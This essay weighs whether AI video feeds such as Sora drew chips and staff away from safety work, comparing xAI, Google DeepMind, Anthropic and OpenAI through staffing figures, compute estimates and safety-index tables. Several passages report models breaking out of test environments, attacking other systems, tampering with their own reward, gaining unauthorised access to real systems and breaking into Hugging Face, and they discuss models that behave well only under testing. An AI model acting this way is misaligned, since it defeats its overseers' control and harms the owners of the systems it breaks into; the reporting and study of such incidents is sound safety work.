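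### What Google DeepMind reports about safety

DeepMind publishes a good deal of safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan, which concentrates on people misusing AI and on AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. To address the second risk, the paper proposes training a model with the help of other AI systems that point out flaws in its answers, because people may not be able to spot them alone. In case that training fails, developers would also monitor the model and limit its access, as a company might with an employee it didn't fully trust.

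The lab has said less about the resources behind this work. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reports that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, but doesn't give the number of people. That growth made the team about 1.9 times its size at the start of 2023. It came before YouTube added Veo 3 to Shorts, so it can't show how the feed affected safety staffing.

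One project that does have a compute figure is *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), a large set of tools for examining what happens inside Gemma 2, a family of small models that anyone can download. Making the tools took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. That model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 4.3 × 10²³ calculations, so the tools took about 6.5 × 10²². An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second and would need about 45,000 hours to make them. At $2 an hour, the compute cost about $90,000.

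Sora was losing that much about every two hours. Closing it for a day would have paid for the compute in about 11 projects the size of *Gemma Scope*. Other safety research needs far more compute, especially work on the largest models, and the estimate leaves out failed experiments and salaries. Still, some valuable safety work needs so little compute that no developer could plausibly say a video feed kept it from doing the work. The *Gemma Scope* team also needed expertise in interpretability, which a developer can't get by freeing up chips.

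Google's record doesn't show that its engagement products weakened its safety research. Google has run one of the world's largest video feeds for as long as it has owned DeepMind, and the lab's safety team still grew. The critic can answer that the team might have grown faster in a company that didn't depend on advertising. DeepMind's papers can't settle that, because they describe only the research it did, not the requests that Google turned down.

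### Anthropic without a video feed

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and safety was central to how they described the company from the start. Anthropic has never offered a video feed, so of the three companies it comes closest to showing what happens to safety work when no engagement product competes for chips. Its safety work still has to compete for chips with demand from other customers.

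By the summer of 2025, demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had outgrown the company's capacity. TechCrunch's *Anthropic unveils new rate limits to curb Claude Code power users* (2025) reported that Anthropic would set weekly limits from late August because some subscribers were running the agent day and night. Watching videos takes up a person's time, which limits use, but a programmer can leave several agents working overnight. One customer on a $200 monthly plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing power.

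The shortage continued after Anthropic began renting chips from SpaceX, which makes a rival chatbot. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reported that the contract runs until May 2029 and that Anthropic was already expanding from SpaceX's first large data centre in Memphis to the second. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so some of Anthropic's capacity depends on a competitor.

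In the terms of the earlier model, coding tools probably have a higher g than a free video app, so Anthropic can buy more chips for all its staff, including safety researchers. But coding tools, unlike a video app, also speed up the work of AI developers, so c, the risk added by an average chip outside safety work, could be much higher for them.

### The engineers Anthropic moved to security

Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a developer taking people off products to reduce risk. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, starting in early April. Some researchers also stopped training new models to help with security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its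 members could go back, and most had done so by early summer.

The security team asked for the effort because it thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic had just developed Claude Mythos, a model that sophisticated attackers might want to steal, and its staff were using large numbers of AI agents that the old monitoring couldn't keep up with. The engineers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services check each other's identity.

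If all 150 worked on this full-time for two to three months, they put in between 25 and 38 person-years. The Sora app's product staff put in about 11 before its launch. Some of Anthropic's effort went to reliability and privacy, which customers would have wanted anyway, and the company had commercial reasons to prevent theft. Still, the episode shows that ordinary product engineers can do useful security work within weeks if someone with authority tells them to stop their other work. Sora's staff might also have been able to do such work, even though their experience seemed a poor match for safety research.

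Anthropic interrupted model development that spring as well. Its models learn partly by practising tasks in what the company calls environments, and a badly made environment can reward a model for cheating. Staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. In April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewards that a model could collect without doing the task.

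To find out whether this mattered, researchers trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training and several released models misbehaved less. Anthropic concluded that the spring's work was a major reason for the difference. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it used a higher concentration of bad environments than ordinary training would, and Anthropic was evaluating its own work.

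The effort also missed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic reported them on 30 July. They happened during tests run by an outside company, where someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic had concentrated on its own systems and reviewed only samples of test transcripts afterwards. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, pointed out that the earliest incident happened in April and that Anthropic didn't notice for about three months. The company began to look on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

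These failures happened at Anthropic, which had a strong reputation for safety, 150 extra engineers working on security and no video feed. Serving Claude to paying customers didn't obviously cause them either. The pace of model development is a better explanation, since Anthropic says it was making training tasks faster than it could vet them.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had weakened one of its main safety commitments weeks before it moved the engineers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

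A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while the others carry on, the most capable models will come from companies that take less care. But every developer in a close race can make this argument. If three developers are within a month of each other, none has a significant lead, so under this rule none would pause, even if all three believed their safeguards were inadequate. The old pledge would have mattered most in that situation.

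The new policy relies partly on published goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy, and warns that many will need company-wide efforts. The reassignment in April was one such effort, so the roadmap had some practical effect. But a goal is less binding than a pledge, because a company that misses a goal can keep training its next model while it tries again.

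After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and halted its riskier training environments for several weeks. The August post distinguished such restraint within a company from an industry-wide agreement, which Anthropic said it wanted as soon as possible. Competition had made the company less willing to promise a full stop on its own. Engagement products played no part in that decision, and a ban on AI video feeds wouldn't have changed it.

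### Why three companies can't establish a cause

| Developer | Product mix | Known scarcity | Safety staffing or spending | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | A chatbot, companions, image and video tools, and a social network, plus chips rented to competitors | Occasional slow service, but enough chips to rent many out | Two or three people for most of 2025, then more recruitment | Good for total spending. Safety staffing comes from unnamed former employees |
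| Google | Search, advertising, YouTube, cloud services, video models and robotics | Rents chips from SpaceX despite making its own | A safety team that grew about 1.9-fold from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, of unknown size | Good for research results, poor for budgets |
| Anthropic | Claude for businesses, programmers and consumers, with no video feed | Usage limits and heavy renting of chips | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy for part of 2026 | Detailed, but mostly the company's own account |

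The figures in the second-to-last column measure different things. xAI's is the size of a permanent team, Google's is a rate of growth, and Anthropic's is a temporary transfer that included work outside safety. They are enough to rank xAI last with some confidence, but ranking Anthropic above Google takes more guesswork.

Even if the order were certain, it could easily be a coincidence. Three companies can be ranked in six ways, so if engagement and safety work were unrelated, the safety ranking would be the exact reverse of the engagement ranking one time in six by chance.

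The companies also differ in ways that could affect both their products and their safety work. Musk holds 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, so his preferences may explain why xAI has both a small safety team and a chatbot that acts jealous. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. People who share that aim are more likely to apply for jobs there, and they may also be less interested in building a video feed. In that case, Anthropic's culture explains both its safety work and its lack of a feed, and making it launch one wouldn't shrink its safety work to xAI's level.

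Age and money also matter, because a young company that is losing money may neglect safety whatever it sells. xAI was two years old in 2025 and hurrying to catch up, whereas DeepMind had been doing research since 2010. Google could pay for safety researchers out of advertising profits, while xAI's losses grew from $1.56 billion in 2024 to $6.36 billion in 2025.

Changes within one company are more informative than differences between companies, because the founders and most of the culture stay the same. xAI began to recruit safety staff after the image scandal but kept Imagine open. Anthropic, which had no feed to close, moved 150 engineers to security and related work. Both companies changed their staffing because managers had become alarmed about a particular danger.

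## Would the resources have gone to risk-reducing work?

OpenAI was short of chips in 2025, and it could have moved the ones Sora used, as it did the following spring. But Sora diverted resources from safety only if some of those chips and people would otherwise have gone to risk-reducing work, and if that work would have made serious harm less likely. Four arguments recur in the debate about these two conditions: that feeds like Sora's crowd out better uses of AI, that they pay for better uses, that they keep chips away from dangerous research, and that they show developers don't expect powerful AI soon.

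### Whether feeds crowd out better uses

When OpenAI launched Sora, the journalist Matthew Yglesias made the first argument as a joke, writing that AI "could cure cancer or make a bunch of videos where people break glass bridges" (quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*). Yglesias thought it was wrong to make money from low-quality content, but he didn't want to ban AI video or the feeds that recommend it, because he thought a free society has to put up with some people doing so.

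Mowshowitz also quoted a prediction by Matt Parlmer that a wave of people would leave OpenAI within a month or two. Parlmer reasoned that people who had joined to cure cancer, and had just become rich by selling shares, wouldn't want to work on a "slop machine". If he had been right, OpenAI could have lost safety researchers because of Sora, even if Sora used none of their chips. But the researchers who explained their departures to the press that winter mostly complained that OpenAI was prioritizing ChatGPT.

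The best reply to Yglesias is that when OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, it wanted the chips for coding and business products, not for curing cancer. Yglesias could answer that those products are at least useful, and he may be right, but that would show only that Sora was wasteful, not that it took resources from safety work. To show that, a critic has to show that safety researchers would have received a noticeable share of the chips.

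### How large the safety share is

No frontier developer appears to publish the share of its compute or staff that goes to risk-reducing work. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team received 1% to 2% of the company's compute, but that covers only one team, which closed in 2024. Headcounts are no more exact. The Washington Post's sources said xAI's competitors had dozens of people on teams dealing with severe risks. If OpenAI had 50, they would be 10% of its roughly 500 researchers but 1.6% of its 3,200 employees.

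These figures also describe the average share of compute used for safety, whereas the safety share in the earlier model is the fraction of additional chips that would go to safety. A company could use 5% of its compute for safety and still give safety researchers none of the chips it frees by closing an app.

Independent ratings are another kind of evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table compares the July 2026 scores with those in the two 2025 editions.

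| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

OpenAI launched the Sora app and Meta launched Vibes in September 2025, and each company's score on the Future of Life Institute's safety index rose while its video feed was running. The scores should have fallen if the feeds had seriously weakened safety work. OpenAI's score was higher in the winter edition, published in December, than before the launch, and it slipped slightly after the app closed. On existential safety, the part of the index closest to alignment research, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in July 2026, although Anthropic has never had a video feed. Meta and xAI got an F.

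The ratings are a poor measure of resources, though. None of the 37 indicators measures a share of compute or staff, so a developer could halve the number of chips its alignment researchers use and its score might not change. The two indicators the institute added in 2026 cover safety incidents and military use. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, reporting and what companies disclosed. xAI's score may be low partly because it didn't answer the institute's survey, but the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

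The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, and several of its reviewers have campaigned on AI, so they probably mark strictly. Strict marking should lower every company's score and matter less for comparisons between companies.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

Three of those reviewers, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell, had earlier helped to write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. VentureBeat reported the proposal a week before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain.

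They argued that the risks were large and research into them was neglected. By one estimate they cited, only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. They didn't calculate the one-third figure from the cost of particular projects, so it is best understood as a judgement that safety should get about as much money as capabilities.

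OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, so the third that the proposal asks for would have been $6.4 billion. On the earlier estimates, Sora used between $175 million and $670 million of compute before OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Even if safety researchers had received all of it, they would have got only 3% to 10% of that one-year amount.

A target of this kind would be hard to enforce. Bengio and colleagues included work on honesty, reliability, bias, dangerous-capability tests and defences against misuse, and many developers do some of this anyway to improve their products. A company could get closer to a third by relabelling that work. The target also applies only to research budgets. OpenAI appears to have moved most of Sora's chips from serving one product to serving others, and the proposal wouldn't have entitled safety researchers to any of them.

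If a developer did move the chips into research, it would matter a great deal which research received them. The next table assumes that OpenAI had added Sora's last roughly 21,000 chips to a pool it split between safety and other work. For the transfer to lower risk overall, a safety chip must lower risk by some multiple of the amount that an average chip used for other work raises it. The final column shows that multiple.

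| Safety share | Chips for safety | Chips for other work | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 420 | 20,580 | 49 |
| 10% | 2,100 | 18,900 | 9 |
| One-third | 7,000 | 14,000 | 2 |

If only 2% of the resources freed by dropping video products went to safety work, someone who fears rapid progress in AI could reasonably prefer that OpenAI kept making videos. That preference would be much harder to defend if the share were one-third. The critics' case against feeds therefore depends on developers committing about that much to safety, which none is known to have done.

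### Whether consumer revenue pays for safety

Altman defended Sora by saying it might help pay for AI that does science. Mowshowitz summarised the motives as "Money, Dear Boy", along with competition for talent and visibility. He accepted this as a reason to sell a video generator, but not to build a social network around it. Sora's finances support his view, since most of its revenue reportedly came from ChatGPT subscribers, who could have paid for the generator without a feed.

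A better version of the defence concerns OpenAI's products as a whole. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". On 24 March 2026, the day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, moved to the Foundation to lead the resilience work, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

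If half of that first $1 billion goes to AI resilience, that half will equal about 2.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. By comparison, 2% of Sora's total compute would have been worth between $3.5 million and $13 million. The Foundation's wealth presumably depends on the company's value, so popular products may fund safety work that wouldn't appear in a count of OpenAI's own chips.

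The critic can reply that the same success pays for far more work on capabilities. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, 50 times what the Foundation promised to spend in its first year. The Foundation also hasn't finished spending the money, and some of it will go to medical research unrelated to AI risk. Sora lost money for six months, so it probably didn't add much to OpenAI's value.

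### Whether entertainment slows dangerous research

Zuckerberg's case for devoting most compute to serving people also works as a defence of Sora. Generating video can take up a huge number of chips and do fairly little harm, so anyone who fears rapid AI progress should be glad that OpenAI used some of its chips that way.

The benefit would have been small. Research took between half and two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or about $22 million to $30 million a day. Sora's $175 million to $670 million would have paid for between six days and a month of research. The app can't have delayed OpenAI by much more than that, and probably delayed it by less, because researchers can work on other things while they wait for chips and some of the chips would have gone to other products.

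OpenAI's plan to use the chips for coding tools helps Zuckerberg's argument. Programmers who build AI use the same coding tools as everyone else, so moving a chip from video to coding may speed up AI research even if OpenAI counts that chip as serving a customer. Altman said the resources would go partly towards automated researchers. If these tools work as he hopes, closing Sora raised c, the added risk from an average chip outside safety work.

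But the chips Sora used to make clips weren't entirely lost to capabilities research. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* compared the app to ChatGPT, which gives OpenAI a lot of feedback for improving its text models. Sora's likes, views and comments could do the same for video and help OpenAI build a world simulator. This is plausible, though pleasing viewers can conflict with getting the physics right. A successful feed would also have given OpenAI more money for chips later, and more influence over any law meant to slow it down.

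Both sides tend to assume that OpenAI would decide where the chips went. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) asks what would happen if a regulator could direct the chips instead. In his model, a developer divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe but can't reduce service to customers too much or delay any new capability beyond a deadline.

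The regulator can get extra chips for safety from customers or from capabilities research. Taking them from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability, but it also exposes people to the risks at each stage for longer and delays better services. Gan finds that customers are the better source if finishing the most advanced AI would greatly improve the services they get. If the improvement would be smaller, the regulator should take chips from capabilities research too.

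In his main example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. Moving chips from customers to safety research, with most of the transfer early on, lowers it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

Gan chose these starting risks, and the improvement depends on how quickly Gan assumes safety researchers learn, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But the model gives a reason to doubt that entertainment is a good use of spare chips. If customers have to give something up, it makes sense to start with whatever they value least per chip, and a video app that most people had stopped opening would be an obvious choice. The improvement depends on the chips going to safety researchers, though, and nobody required OpenAI to send them there.

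Gan also discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Unless the rules specified which services counted, a developer could use a video feed to meet its minimum for customers. But it would still have to meet the minimum for safety research, so opening or closing a feed would matter much less.

### Whether more safety work would lower risk

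Safety researchers might not have reduced risk even if they had received Sora's chips. Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers can't solve the main safety problems simply by using more compute to train bigger models, and that it isn't clear whether technical work can solve them in time. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the companies' efforts on existential safety as "entirely inadequate". They doubted methods that inspect a model's internal workings or its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

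More capable AI tools could make each safety researcher more productive. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its research systems, or contact other agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These attempts test whether the barriers would hold against a model trying to get out. Gan used Anthropic's Claude, a tool for programmers, to check the algebra and write the simulations for his paper on allocating compute to safety.

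In Bostrom's view, the important question is whether such tools speed up safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away and its safeguards are 30 months away, so they will arrive six months late. The table shows three possibilities.

| Effect of AI tools | Capability arrives | Safeguards arrive | Safeguards late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
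| Both kinds of work take half as long | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| Capabilities work takes half as long, safety work a fifth less time | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |

In this example, an equal speed-up shortens the dangerous period but leaves only a year to pass laws or train inspectors, and coding tools don't make either much faster. A speed-up that favours capabilities doubles the period.

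AI tools may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. An AI agent can quickly check whether it has raised a model's test score, but it is harder to check whether it has made a model trustworthy, because a capable model may behave well only when it is being tested. Looking for holes in a security barrier also gives clear results, so AI tools may help security more than alignment. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with solid tests of how well its models can do research on their own, but these tests don't show which field benefits more. Developers that claim to be automating research could report separately how much time the tools save their safety and capabilities teams.

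### Whether Sora's staff could have switched

People are harder to move than chips, but how much harder depends on the work. Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers showed that product staff can do useful security work within weeks. OpenAI had plenty of similar work to do after the summer of 2026, when it rebuilt its research systems so that models have fewer privileges, run on isolated virtual machines and can't reach the internet. An engineer who has kept a large consumer app running probably already knows a good deal about this kind of work.

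Alignment research requires more specialised skills. Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models and will send a team of six for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will examine whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it if they did. Few people who designed a video feed could do this work without retraining. Sora's researchers knew how to train large models and run experiments, which would have helped, but they wanted to work on video and world simulation.

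Apollo's team will put in about two person-years, compared with the estimated 11 that Sora's product staff put in before the app's launch. If just a fifth of the Sora staff's time had been useful to safety, it would have roughly matched Apollo's contribution. So diverting the staff may have set safety work back more than diverting the chips did, provided that managers would otherwise have assigned the staff to safety. OpenAI doesn't appear to have moved them to safety work when it closed the app.

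### What a feed implies about OpenAI's expectations

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked why a company expecting AGI soon would bother with Sora. His question was partly about diversion, but it also suggested that OpenAI's leaders might not believe their own predictions. Newport was just as unimpressed in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* and correctly doubted that the app would last, partly because of what it cost to run.

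Launching a feed is stronger evidence that a company's leaders don't expect AGI soon the less likely they would be to launch one if they did. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI's leaders expected AGI soon, and that this belief would make them half as likely to launch a feed. After the launch, that person's estimate should fall to about 33%. But if the belief would leave them nearly as likely to launch one, because they would need the money even more, the estimate should hardly change.

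A company that expects AGI soon has reasons to build a feed, given Altman's need for capital and CivAI's point about feedback. The project was also small, since the credits for Sora 2 listed only about 5% of OpenAI's researchers. Within six months, OpenAI had closed the app to concentrate on agents, which it would have had less reason to do if it had given up on powerful AI.

Silly videos also don't show that the technology has stalled. Masley points out in *Slop implies capability* that a system able to make a photorealistic video of almost anyone in almost any situation is hard to dismiss as "glorified autocomplete". People can reasonably dislike what a model makes and still be impressed by its abilities.

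The argument about expectations also conflicts with the argument that feeds are reckless. OpenAI can't risk distractions from safety if AGI is near, but if it is far off, there is time for revenue from a consumer product to fund safety research. A critic could consistently say that OpenAI's leaders wrongly believe AGI is far off, but would then need evidence about the technology as well as the app.

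### What moved resources towards safety in 2026

The largest known shift at OpenAI in 2026 followed a security failure. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models for offensive cyber skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI's tests of a new model, Astra, gave results so strong that the company couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk.

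OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Constantin reported that the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and have people try to break into them. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller jobs and tests to check its safeguards. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down, but it disclosed its own partial pause in training at the end of August.

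By November, OpenAI had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before each new stage of development and use, and it has acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

OpenAI hasn't said how much compute any of this involved, so a comparison with Sora can only be rough. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would spend about $1.9 billion on compute every two weeks. If the paused training would have used a tenth of that, the pause freed $190 million of compute, slightly more than the low estimate for everything Sora used before OpenAI announced Sora's closure. Some of those chips may have gone to other commercial work or sat idle, so this isn't an estimate of new spending on safety. But the pause also delayed more capable models, and someone worried about their dangers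 might value that delay more than the freed chips.

Outside pressure explains some of the later changes. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He accused the company of putting growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. The same week, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements with Apollo and the other three assessors. OpenAI linked these to a voluntary accord it had signed with the White House. The company promised Apollo the compute needed for independent tests but didn't say how much. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they gave outside evaluators less access than Altman had promised in September, when he said they would have the same access as employees.

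OpenAI was also losing people who worked on safety. David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports for major launches, resigned in October. He argued that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough and that new rules wouldn't be enough unless their culture changed. Zvi reported in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week.
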